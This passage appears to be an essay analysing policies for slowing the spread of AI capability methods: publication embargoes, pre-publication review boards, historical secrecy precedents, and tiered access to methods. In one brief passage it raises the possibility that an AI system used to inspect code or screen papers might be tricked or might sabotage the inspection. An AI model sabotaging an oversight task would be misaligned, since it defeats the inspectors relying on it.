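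### Allowing for rediscovery

A simple model treats rediscovery time as exponential with mean *T*, which means that the chance of rediscovery in the next week stays the same however long the method has been hidden. The chance that it is still hidden after time *t* is e^(−*t*/*T*). Adding up that chance over the length of the embargo gives the expected delay:

expected delay = *T*(1 − e^(−*D*/*T*)).

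The values of *T* below are illustrative, not measured. The computation factors convert the expected delay from a six-month embargo into multiples of computation, assuming threefold and sixfold yearly improvement.

| *T* | Expected delay, six-month embargo | Factor at threefold | Factor at sixfold | Expected delay, one-year embargo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rediscovery | 6 months | 1.7 | 2.4 | 12 months |
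| 12 months | 4.7 months | 1.5 | 2.0 | 7.6 months |
| 3 months | 2.6 months | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.9 months |
| 1 month | 1.0 month | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.0 month |

When *T* is three months, doubling the embargo from six months to a year adds less than two weeks of expected delay, but authors whose methods nobody else finds must wait six months longer. A long embargo therefore makes sense only for methods that others are unlikely to find.

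*T* also depends on whom the rule is meant to delay. If a rich company rediscovers a method and keeps it secret, the public is still delayed even though the company has caught up. That outcome could still satisfy a drafter worried about hidden clusters, but not one worried about a race between large companies.

### How quickly rivals catch up

OpenAI's o1 is a well-known example of a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first version in September 2024 and said it had used reinforcement learning, but did not publish the training method. About four months later, in January 2025, DeepSeek released R1 with downloadable weights and a paper explaining how it trained the model. Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*, describes R1 as rivalling o1 at a thirtieth of the cost.

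Those four months are only a rough guide to *T*. OpenAI must have had its method for some time before the release, and DeepSeek may also have begun its own work before the release. Every rival also learned from the release that the approach worked. Hagendorff uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "idea hazard" for this kind of danger, since knowing that something is possible can be enough to start others working on it. An embargo that also kept the result secret would probably have stayed effective for longer.

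Comparisons between models with downloadable weights and closed models provide more systematic evidence. Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, which *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes as slightly wider than the gap in October 2025. *How far behind are open models?* put the lag at four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can tune a model to tests they have seen.

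Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking ability separately. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it found that two leading open models of 2026 trailed the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI put the lag in hacking at six to seven months.

The lag between models can be longer than the rediscovery time, *T*, because even a developer who learned a method on the first day would need months to gather chips and data, train a model and test it. It can also be shorter, because open developers learn from published papers and can train on the answers of closed models without rediscovering anything. An embargo on the papers would probably lengthen the lag.

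This difficulty is smaller when comparing closed companies, because they publish little about their recipes. Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models of late 2025, which came from several companies, lay within about 0.2 units of each other on a scale where the frontier rises 0.55 units a year, a spread of a little over four months. For methods that competent rivals are already looking for, a plausible guess is that *T* is between three months and a year.

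### What software flaws add

Researchers have measured rediscovery more directly for flaws in software. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* reports a 2017 study in which RAND, a research institute, examined a private collection of secret flaws. The chance that an outsider would find a given flaw was under 1% in the first ninety days and 5.7% within a year. At a constant rate, 5.7% a year means a *T* of about 17 years. The collection was small and may have been unusual.

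*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) counted how often two separate parties reported the same software flaw. This happened with 12.7% of the more than 2,600 flaws studied, ranging from 10.8% for the Chrome browser to 21.9% for Android. For those two products, over 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in a widely used encryption library, went unnoticed for three years before two teams found it within days of each other.

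These results don't fit the exponential model well. Most flaws were never found again, and the rest were often found quickly. If training methods behave the same way, the embargoes that fail would mostly do so in their first weeks, and a method still secret after that would stay secret for longer than the formula predicts. Some extensions would then be worthwhile, provided whoever grants them first checks whether anyone else is close to finding the method.

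AI has since made duplicate discoveries more common. In spring 2026, developers discussed the problem in an oss-security mailing list thread titled "Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age". Greg KH (2026), who helps maintain the Linux kernel, wrote that different groups were reporting the same flaw within the few days it takes to merge a fix. Bagnall (2026), a developer of the file-sharing software Samba, estimated that the project received more than one report for perhaps a third of its valid security bugs. One participant argued that developers should treat any flaw found by a language model as already public, because anyone else who asks a similar question will get a similar answer.

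### When AI systems do the research

Laboratories could also discover the same training methods independently if they give the same problems to similar AI systems. Anthropic and OpenAI, for instance, separately found weaknesses in internet cryptography in 2026. But checking a software flaw takes minutes, while testing a training method at scale can take thousands of chips. AI would therefore shorten *T* most for methods that need few chips to test, and more for the leading companies, which have the best AI researchers, than for the public.

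Faster research also raises *g*, which partly makes up for a smaller *T*. If AI doubles the speed of all research, a sixfold yearly improvement becomes 36-fold, and a *T* of twelve months becomes six. The expected delay from a six-month embargo falls from 4.7 months to 3.8, but the corresponding computation factor rises from 2.0 to 3.1.

Whether the embargo has become better or worse depends on its purpose. It would give legislators and inspectors less of the calendar time they need, and it would give companies that could use the withheld methods a larger lead over everyone who could not.

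### DeepMind's six-month embargo

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back papers for six months if it considered them strategic. Researchers also needed several approvals to publish, according to Investing.com's summary of the story, *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). The motive was commercial. Former staff said the company was reluctant to release work that could help competitors or make its Gemini model look bad.

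The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) reports that seven current and former DeepMind scientists told a newspaper about stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. DeepMind replied that it was still committed to advancing AI research while balancing this against its strategic and competitive interests. It is unclear how much the restrictions slowed rivals.

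The case shows how an embargo can extend to work unrelated to methods. Researchers said DeepMind also held back findings about weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. A legal embargo should explicitly exempt evaluations and criticism, or companies could use it as an excuse to withhold them.

The policy also complicates the choice of when a legal embargo should begin. If a company already waits six months before releasing a paper, a six-month embargo that begins when the paper is deposited on the first day of that wait adds no delay. One that begins when the paper is submitted to a journal, after the wait, would make the total delay a year.

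### The staged release of GPT-2

The best-documented delay in AI concerned a model rather than a method. In February 2019 OpenAI published a paper on GPT-2, its new text generator, along with the smallest version (124 million parameters). Because it worried about misuse, it released the larger versions in stages, with 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, explains that the pauses left time to study risks and benefits as the models grew.

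The public had no access to the full model for about six of those nine months. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. Some groups also withheld their models. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the independent researcher Conor Leahy announced that he had replicated the model and intended to release it in open defiance of OpenAI, but he later decided against it.

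Later that August, a team at Brown University released its own version with 1.5 billion parameters. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues argued that OpenAI's strategy relied on the model being hard to replicate. They could work from OpenAI's published paper, so their success is better evidence of how easily a known method can be copied than of how easily a secret one can be rediscovered.

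OpenAI and outside researchers used the delay to study the model's risks. Researchers at Cornell found that people gave text from the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next size down. This small difference made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. Another group showed that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, but considered it too unreliable to use alone. When the full model came out in November, OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse. The delay may have worked, but it seems more likely that the model was never very dangerous, since larger models were already available.

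A leak can end a staged release early. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a website before releasing the weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the weights leaked after twelve days, whereas serious research on social effects usually takes weeks, months or years.

### Is there a fix for a training method?

Security researchers who delay news of a software flaw wait for a definite event, such as a repair or a deadline. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives a developer 90 days to repair a flaw before the team makes it public. If the repair comes in time, the team waits another 30 days so that users can install it. Google Project Zero (2019) explains that a deadline gives developers a reason to hurry, and that attackers may already have found the same flaw. According to The Verge Today,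 the team can add 14 days for a late repair, but allows only seven days in total if attackers are already using the flaw.

In 2025 the team began announcing, within about a week of reporting each flaw, which product was affected and when the deadline would expire (Willis, 2025). An embargo office could publish a similar register of held papers, though the entries would have to be vague. A rival would learn little from "a new optimizer, held until June", but many people would start looking for "an optimizer that halves the cost of training".

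AI is also straining the deadlines. Stanley (2026), who coordinates repairs for large open-source projects, wrote in the same mailing-list thread that embargoes were already limited to 90 days but the flood of reports was overwhelming the process. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that an open model could turn repairs to the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the repairs, at about $1,000 per attack. Bagnall concludes that developers now have more reason to release their repairs at the same time, even if secrecy beforehand matters less.

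Training methods have no exact equivalent of a software patch. Patching makes a security flaw useless to attackers, but an optimizer works as well after a six-month delay as before it. Delaying publication therefore helps only if somebody uses the time to prepare for everyone having the method.

Under a limit on chips, regulators could prepare for a method's publication by lowering the limit. If the method cut the computation needed for training by a factor of three, they could lower the threshold for banned training runs from 10²⁴ to about 3 × 10²³ FLOP and start monitoring clusters of more than five H100s instead of sixteen. Six months might be enough to find the additional clusters and register their owners. But regulators could lower the limits only a few times before they covered ordinary consumer computers, which Scher and colleagues do not want anyone to monitor.

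Preparation could also mean defending against what better models can do. AISI describes the lag of open models behind closed ones as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to strengthen their systems. Such a delay helps against hacking because defenders know roughly what to repair. It helps less with a general method, since defenders can't tell from a paper about an optimizer which dangerous tasks it will help future models do. The office should therefore record what preparation each hold is for, and release the paper when that work is done or when the office finds that nobody is doing it.

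### Signs that an embargo is failing

The clearest warning that the policy is not working is that officials extend most holds, because either the original period was too short for the preparation or nobody is preparing. The office should publish how many papers it is holding, for how long, and how often it extends the holds, even when it cannot describe the papers.

Frequent rediscovery would lead to disputes over priority. Two teams might deposit the same method a month apart, or an outsider might publish it while the first team was still waiting to publish. A deposit receipt can show who finished first, but hiring committees would also have to accept it as evidence. Otherwise, young researchers would lose credit for their best work, and some would leave for countries or companies with looser rules. They would take their knowledge of the held methods with them, which would weaken the embargo.

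Rivals publishing first is the most useful sign, because it lets the office estimate *T*. If others publish a share *p* of the held methods before an embargo of length *D* ends, the exponential model gives *T* = −*D*/ln(1 − *p*). With a six-month embargo, *T* is about a year if the share is 40%, and under three months if it is 90%. At 90%, the office could cut the embargo to three months and lose less than a month of expected delay. The estimate would leave out rivals who find a method and keep it secret, so the true *T* for large companies would be shorter.

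## Reviewing papers before publication

An embargo delays every covered paper for the same length of time, whether or not it is dangerous. A review board would read each paper and could clear most of them within days. This should delay less research in adjacent fields, provided the reviewers can recognise a method relevant to AI capabilities from a draft.

### Setting up a board

Scher would require "high-risk organizations and researchers" to submit their work for review before publishing it. He means those relatively likely to do important restricted research, either because they have the skills and resources or because their lawful work is close to it. OpenAI and Anthropic would qualify. He estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide have skills relevant to frontier development, few enough for a review board to keep a list. Everyone else could publish freely, or ask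 the board for an opinion if in doubt. The requirement should cover code, blog posts and talks as well as papers, because otherwise the next algorithm like Muon would avoid review. Scher points out that some computer scientists work partly in public, in open code repositories, and that those in high-risk categories would have to stop.

By the time a paper reaches the board, a dozen people may know the result and a doctoral student may have spent two years on it. Scher therefore also suggests that high-risk organisations register their research plans in advance. This would mainly stop people from breaking the rules by accident, and anyone who skipped registration would have little excuse later. But predicting where the work will lead is even harder from a plan than from a finished paper.

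The board needs members who have trained large models, because few other people can tell which methods will work at scale. Most people with that experience work for companies whose papers, or rivals' papers, the board would review. The board could recruit people who left those companies at least two years earlier, along with mathematicians and neuroscientists who would notice when a decision would damage their fields.

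Researchers' willingness to cooperate also depends on who hosts the review board. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, asked machine learning researchers how far they trusted various bodies to shape AI in the public interest, on a scale from 0 to 3. Scientific associations and intergovernmental research organisations scored above 2, and the United Nations scored 1.74. Researchers working in the United States gave the US military 0.73. The answers date from 2019, but researchers would probably still be more candid in submissions to a board at a national academy than to one at a defence ministry.

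Authors would answer a short set of questions, and reviewers would check the answers:

- How large is the compute-equivalent gain, at what scale, and compared with which older method?
- Who could use the method from the paper alone, and who would also need the code, the settings or a large cluster?
- Who already has it or is likely to find it within a year?
- Which safety research or other science depends on it?
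- Could a shorter version keep most of the scientific value?

The board could then choose among five decisions.

| Decision | Effect | Suitable case |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Authors publish at once | The gain is small or the method is already public |
| Edit | Authors remove named passages | The risk comes from code or settings, and the finding stands without them |
| Delay | Authors wait for a fixed period | Inspectors or defenders have a definite use for the time |
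| Restrict | Only approved readers get the full text | Other experts need to check work that would be risky to publish |
| Refuse | Nobody may publish the method | The gain is large, the method is cheap to use and hard to rediscover, and no milder decision would do |

A workable timetable might allow ten working days for a first look and another 45 days for papers that need a full review. If the board misses a deadline, the authors should be free to publish. A government would then have to pay for enough reviewers, since authors could publish any paper caught in a backlog. Someone could exploit this by overwhelming the board with submissions, so the chair should be able to extend the deadline for a named paper once, by two weeks.

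People who took no part in the first decision should hear appeals. Authors need written reasons for a refusal so that they can contest it. But a letter explaining exactly why a method is dangerous is itself sensitive, so the board might have to show it only to them. A refusal should lapse after a year unless the board renews it, because by then the method may be public elsewhere. In the United States, courts would probably require further safeguards.

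### Weighing misuse against defence

The five questions draw on a test from *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020). Shevlane and Dafoe wrote the paper after the dispute over GPT-2, in which both sides had borrowed ideas from computer security. Disclosing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers, because programmers can usually fix it within weeks and send the fix to everyone over the internet. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that disclosure in AI favored defenders in the same way.

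Under their test, publication does harm on balance if it helps people misuse a technology more than it helps others prevent the misuse. A reviewer first asks whether potential misusers already know the result, would discover it alone or would hear it from each other. The reviewer then asks whether they could understand the paper and use it, which depends on how much else they would need. After asking the same questions about the defenders, the reviewer considers whether any good defence exists, how many people would work on one, and how much it would cost to put in place.

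The answers differ greatly between fields. The blueprint of a uranium centrifuge helps a country make a bomb but doesn't help its neighbours build better bunkers. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out the master key to a building from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. In a case closer to AI, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. Warning people about the trick gives limited protection, because they can't easily stop recognising each other by voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research worsens misuse in a significant fraction of cases.

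They also describe a "Goldilocks zone" of people who are skilled enough to use a result but not to discover it. Publication helps these people most, and who they are depends on what the authors release. An original idea is most useful to strong teams that had nearly reached it. Code helps weaker teams, since a strong one can write its own from the paper, and trained weights help those who can't afford to train a model. So a board that deletes the code and leaves the explanation will slow amateurs but have little effect on a well-staffed company.

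Two pieces of their advice would change how a board works. The first is to judge a whole line of research, including what will probably follow, instead of the weaknesses of a single paper. For example, some people objected to holding back GPT-2 because its text was hard to steer, but researchers soon built models that could write to a given title. The second is that researchers should ignore the excuse that somebody else will publish the same thing soon, and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

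### When the misuser is an ordinary developer

A company that intends no harm may still cause it with capability-relevant methods. Shevlane and Dafoe briefly consider such cases, replacing the attacker with someone who uses a technology carelessly or puts other goals ahead of avoiding the risks. For capability-relevant methods, this would be a developer who trains a model too capable for anyone to control. The defenders would be safety researchers, inspectors who enforce limits on training, and people who protect computer systems.

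Suppose a paper describes a way of filtering training data that halves the computation needed for a given result. The leading companies probably have something similar, so they gain little from reading it, as does a student with one chip. But a firm with 5,000 chips could start using the method next month, when it might have taken a year to find it alone. Inspectors also benefit, because they learn that a run of 10²⁴ FLOP can now produce what used to take twice as much, and can lower their limit. The test therefore supports briefing the inspectors privately and withholding the filter from everyone else.

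This answer is useful, but the test has several problems. One is that misusers and defenders are often the same people. A company that might train a dangerous model also employs many of the researchers who would try to make it safe, so a paper that helps one group also helps the other.

Shevlane and Dafoe also suggest that researchers could delay publishing a technology with an unsafe fault, such as a text generator that produces offensive text, until they have repaired the fault. Like embargoes, this doesn't help with an optimizer, which has no fault to repair.

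More seriously, almost every efficiency method would fail the test, because a better optimizer nearly always helps developers more than defenders. A board that applied the test strictly would in effect ban publication. To avoid this, it would need to exempt papers with gains below some minimum, and setting that minimum requires a judgement about how much progress is tolerable. Small gains can still add up, so it would help to review whole lines of research. For optimizers, the board could keep a running total and become stricter once the year's published gains, multiplied together, reached 1.5x. This would be unfair to later authors, whose papers could be refused because of gains that others had published.

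The advice to ignore other people's publications should also be limited to authors whom the board covers, since the board will see their rival papers too. Refusing a paper gains nothing once a foreign laboratory that the board does not cover, such as DeepSeek, publishes a similar method.

Finally, the test deals only with security. Shevlane and Dafoe leave out economic growth, scientific progress and the other benefits of publication, and say that somebody must weigh these separately. A board of only security specialists might never weigh them.

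### Fission, ciphers and influenza

Physicists tried voluntary secrecy before they had a committee to review papers. In early 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, asked colleagues to stop publishing on nuclear fission. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris declined, and in April it reported in *Nature* that each fission released about 3.5 neutrons. The figure was too high, but readers could infer from it that a chain reaction was probably possible. Physicists in Germany wrote to their government about uranium the same month.

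In 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded the National Research Council in Washington to set up a committee to review papers before publication. Journal editors sent it papers on fission, and it advised them which ones to hold back. The scheme began too late to stop a June 1940 paper on element 93, neptunium, which pointed the way to plutonium. After that it worked well. The paper announcing plutonium reached *Physical Review* in January 1941 but wasn't published until 1946.

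The most famous withheld result was Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson's finding, at Columbia University in spring 1940, that graphite absorbs few enough neutrons to be used in a reactor. Szilard pressed for secrecy, and Fermi reluctantly agreed, before the committee was fully operating. In 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured an absorption about twice as high, probably because his graphite was impure. The German project relied on heavy water instead, which was scarce and came mainly from one plant in Norway.

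If Fermi had published, Bothe would have had a reason to doubt his own figure. This might not have changed the German project, because another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, identified the impurities, and officials seem to have thought that purer graphite would cost too much. Still, withholding one number may have kept a rival using a worse approach for years. The closest equivalent in AI would be a result showing that a method works at scale even though it fails in small tests.

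Withholding papers also revealed that the research was secret. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on fission had disappeared from American journals, concluded that the work was now secret, and wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet bomb project. A board that refused every paper on one topic would send the same signal, so it would do better to keep approving unimportant papers on that topic.

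Cryptographers considered prepublication review in peacetime, and they did not all want secrecy. In the late 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, worried that university research would reveal its methods or strengthen foreign ciphers. In 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended that authors voluntarily send their papers to the NSA, which could ask for changes but not enforce them. One member, the computer scientist George Davida, dissented.

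Many researchers cooperated, and the agency seldom objected. When it did object in 1989, it failed to keep the paper secret. Xerox had submitted the paper, in which its employee Ralph Merkle described two new ciphers, Khufu and Khafre. The NSA asked the company not to publish, and Xerox, which had large government contracts, complied. But a reviewer had passed a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who put it on the internet. Merkle presented the ciphers at a conference the following year.

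Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it passed between ferrets through the air. In December 2011 the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work. In March 2012, after reading revised versions, the board voted unanimously in favor of publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 in favor of publishing the main contents of Fouchier's. Both papers appeared in full by the end of June.

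The revised papers made the viruses look less dangerous than the board had feared, and members heard more about how the mutations could help scientists watch for a natural outbreak. The board had tried to have the papers edited and the details given only to people who needed them, but members learned that the government had no practical way to limit access that way. That left the board to choose between publishing and suppressing useful work. Four months of publicity had also made both papers far better known.

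The nearest precedent in AI is milder. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, began requiring authors to describe the wider impact of their work, and sent some papers to ethics advisers. It received more than 9,400 submissions and, according to Zhang and colleagues, rejected four on ethical grounds. Rejection only kept a paper off the conference programme. Authors could still post rejected papers online, and many authors had posted their papers before submitting them. The experience shows that a conference can add a layer of review with little burden, but it provides little evidence about whether reviewers could keep a method from spreading.

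### What researchers said they would accept

Zhang and colleagues also asked whether research institutions should practise pre-publication review. They wrote to 3,030 researchers with papers at NeurIPS or a similar conference, and 524 (17%) answered at least part of the survey in September and October 2019. Of these, 59% agreed (20% strongly and 39% somewhat). Support was higher among people who knew more about AI safety or thought it deserved more priority.

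The question described a strong norm or policy of serious discussion about the ethics of publishing. It didn't mention a government board, and someone who would welcome discussion with colleagues might well oppose a regulator with the power to block publication. Respondents were also more likely than non-respondents to work at universities, and all of them answered before ChatGPT existed, so the 59% is best read as a record of opinion at that time.

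In the same survey, 84% of respondents said researchers must share a high-level description of their methods every time, while only 22% said this of the trained model. A board worried about misuse of finished models would therefore face less conflict with researchers than one concerned with capability-relevant methods, which would often have to withhold the part they feel most strongly about sharing. The latter board could expect more cooperation if it removed code and settings than if it refused publication, although such edits protect less against skilled teams.

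### False alarms and missed papers

Even a good reviewer will stop many harmless papers if dangerous ones are rare. In this invented example, authors write 50,000 machine learning papers a year, and 1% are sensitive. A reviewer catches 90% of the sensitive papers and wrongly flags 5% of the others. The alternative is to screen only the 2,000 papers from listed high-risk organisations, 200 of which are sensitive.

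| | All papers | Listed organisations only |
|---|---|---|
| Papers screened | 50,000 | 2,000 |
| Sensitive papers among them | 500 | 200 |
| Papers flagged | 2,925 | 270 |
| Flagged and sensitive | 450 | 180 |
| Flagged but harmless | 2,475 | 90 |
| Sensitive papers that go out unflagged | 50 | 320 |

If the board screens everything, 85% of the papers it flags are harmless, compared with a third if it screens only the listed organisations. The second approach delays far less research, but 300 sensitive papers are published without screening, and the reviewer misses 20 more.

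The general formula explains the difference. If a share *p* of papers is sensitive, and a reviewer catches a share *s* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, the share of flagged papers that are really sensitive is

*sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

If 1% of papers are sensitive and a reviewer flags 90% of those, the reviewer would have to cut the share of other papers flagged by mistake from 5% to about 0.9% before half the flagged papers were sensitive. Choosing whose papers to review raises the share that are sensitive, and is much easier than reducing mistakes that much.

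The workload differs just as much. If two people each spent six hours on every flagged paper, the broad system would take about 35,000 hours a year, which is full-time work for roughly twenty experts, while the narrow one would need two. There may not be twenty suitable people willing to leave well-paid research to review papers.

It is also optimistic to assume that a reviewer would catch 90%. In 2014 NeurIPS had two separate committees judge the same 166 papers, and their accept-or-reject decisions differed on roughly a quarter of them. Those committees were judging quality, which reviewers do all the time. Predicting which method will matter at an untried scale must be harder.

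Scher suggests automated classifiers to speed up the review. An AI system could read all 50,000 papers in a day, so a board could screen everyone's papers without hiring a large staff. The board might set the classifier to flag only the clearest cases outside the listed organisations. If that setting caught half of the 300 sensitive papers there and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the harmless ones, it would add 150 sensitive papers and about 239 harmless ones. The combined system would catch 330 of the 500 sensitive papers, and half of everything it flagged would be sensitive. That looks better than either approach alone, though it depends on a classifier that nobody has tested on this task.

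An author with access to a similar AI system could also reword a paper until the classifier passed it, for instance by presenting a general training method as a tool for weather forecasting. Scher mentions related difficulties with using AI to inspect companies' code. Inspectors would need to know that the system was competent, that nobody could trick it, and that it wasn't sabotaging the inspection. The board's computers would also be an obvious target for spies, because they would hold the world's best collection of unpublished methods.

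### Who decides what to cut

Companies have good commercial reasons to withhold the same passages that a safety board would remove. A dispute in autumn 2026 about outside evaluators, who study AI companies' models and safety practices, suggests how those reasons could affect what gets published. In September Dario Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI made a similar promise days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that their trade secrets would be revealed.

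*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over evaluators' reports until at least 5 October, and that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, while it kept a right to review and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports, but would usually remove secret details and let evaluators say when it had made large cuts.

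A company with the right to cut material from a review does not always use it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or removed any part of it, but made no redactions. They worked only from the company's internal report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a study of four companies, found that redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text.

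The outcome was different when evaluators had more access. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. The company said it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some could help malicious actors and some, such as training details, is commercially sensitive. When METR published its assessment of AI-assisted research in November, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence for the main conclusions. METR kept the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material.

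A committee of the British Parliament then asked why the cuts were made. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, answered on 4 December that the missing information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. She declined to give the committee the full report, and accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. The matter was important because METR had found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

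Anthropic's reason may be sincere, and a rule against spreading capability-relevant methods would require some of the same cuts. But nobody outside the company can tell which passages it removed for safety and which for profit, and removing a passage would often serve both purposes. Under a review board, a company should therefore be able to request cuts, but members with no stake in the company should decide whether to make them, record the reasons, and keep the full text where a legislature's cleared staff could read it.

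Board members would also have conflicts of interest. A member employed by one company would read its rivals' best methods before they were published, and the board could pass secrets among the companies most able to use them. Reuters reports that the companies have the same fear about evaluators who work inside them. Measures under discussion include having company staff observe the evaluators and barring anyone from working inside two companies at once. A board could adopt the second measure and also bar former members from working at AI companies for a year or two, although that would make recruitment even harder.

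Companies could also misuse a board by pressing it to refuse a competitor's paper or one that criticizes them. DeepMind has reportedly withheld findings about a rival's weaknesses, so a review rule, like an embargo, should exempt evaluations and criticism unless they contain a usable method.

### When one author ignores the decision

A board's refusal lasts only as long as everyone who knows the method respects it, so it can fail without a break-in. Joliot published despite Szilard's efforts to keep fission research secret, and one reviewer leaked a paper that the NSA had asked Xerox not to publish. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of the Brown students who replicated GPT-2 partly to show that withholding it was futile.

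The risk of a leak grows with the number of people who know the method. If each of *n* people independently has a chance *q* of leaking it during the year, the chance that it stays secret is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. If *q* is set at 2% for illustration, that chance is 90% with five people and 67% with twenty. A full review adds board members, outside experts and an appeal panel to the authors and their colleagues, so it can easily double the number who know. It would be sensible to show most reviewers only the part they need and to consult outside experts only on the hardest cases.

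Carelessness is probably a greater risk than defiance. An author might leave the code in a public repository, describe the method in a job talk or send an early draft to a friend. The board could reduce this risk by asking for a list of everyone who has the paper and by telling the authors plainly what they may still discuss. If the method gets out anyway, the board should lift its refusal at once.

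### Does refused work go out of sight?

Researchers who expect a refusal may stop submitting papers. They might move abroad, or join a company that uses their method without publishing it. The public, and perhaps officials, would then know less about AI research. Shevlane and Dafoe note that open publication shows outsiders what laboratories are doing, which they need to know to hold the laboratories to account.

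Supporters of a halt reply that hidden research is slower and easier to contain than published research. Most people and companies obey the law, and Scher speculatively guesses that criminalization would leave between 1% and 10% of the present effort. Researchers who break the law would lose most of their colleagues and would eventually have to test their ideas at larger scale, on big clusters that are hard to hide. Inspectors who check the training code on monitored clusters could notice an unfamiliar method.

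Scher lists other ways to find hidden work. Governments could pay informants, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) does for financial crimes. The SEC offers them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Inspectors could also test a company's models for improvements that its declared methods don't explain, although Scher warns that such tests can only show where to look further. People who defy the rules for ideological reasons may publish their work, and inspectors can read their papers, just as the International Atomic Energy Agency reads the scientific literature on nuclear work.

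This reply is fairly strong for a full halt, in which the research itself is illegal, but much weaker for a review board alone. If a company may lawfully develop a method and use it in its products, rejecting the paper would not deter anyone from doing the work, and an inspector who found the method on a cluster would not have found a violation. Small experiments would go undetected under either arrangement.

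The board does have one advantage over the secrecy that companies already practise, because officials could read the papers it refuses. They would then know more about the state of the art than they do now, when companies can keep a method secret without telling anyone. This works only if authors have reasons to submit. A dated receipt would protect their claim to the discovery, and the board could promise not to use a submission as evidence against its author. Companies that never planned to publish would still have nothing to submit, so officials would see their methods only if companies had a separate duty to report them.

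## Publishing the finding and limiting access to the method

The board that reviewed the bird flu papers had no practical way to show the details only to scientists who needed them. Tiered access is an attempt to create one. Researchers publish the finding, and an office decides how much of the method each applicant may see.

Publishing the finding but limiting access to the method should harm science less than refusing publication or imposing a long embargo, because everyone learns the result at once and some researchers can build on it. Whether it slows the spread of capability-relevant methods depends on how much the public part reveals and what approved readers do with the restricted part.

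### Splitting a result into parts

Suppose a company finds a way of filtering training text that halves the computation needed for a given result. An office could treat at least six parts of that finding separately.

| Part | In this example | Access |
|---|---|---|
| That it is possible | Better filtering can halve the cost of training | Public |
| How well it works | The gain at several sizes of training run, against a named older filter | Public |
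| The idea | What the filter looks for and why that helps | Named readers who sign an agreement |
| The code | The program that scores each document | Approved users run it on a controlled server |
| The full recipe | How the filter fits with the settings and stages of a large run | Auditors and inspectors |
| The data | The filtered text | Stays on the server, where users can compute with it |

Withholding the method is only useful if people can't easily rebuild it from the published finding. An engineer who knows that Muon evens out the patterns in each update can quickly write the code, so publishing the idea and withholding the code would protect almost nothing. Withholding works better for a data filter. "Prefer text that explains things" is a usable idea, but someone who has only that sentence still needs months of testing.

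*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) distinguishes between releasing a tool's code, its training data and its trained weights. The code alone may be enough for other scientists to judge what the developers contributed. Adding the data lets a competent user with enough computing power train an equivalent model, while releasing the weights provides the finished model. Carter and Butchello point out that releasing the code and data without the weights can still limit access if few people can afford the training. For general-purpose AI, the cost of training would keep out students and hobbyists, but not companies with large computing clusters.

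### The Paraphrase Project

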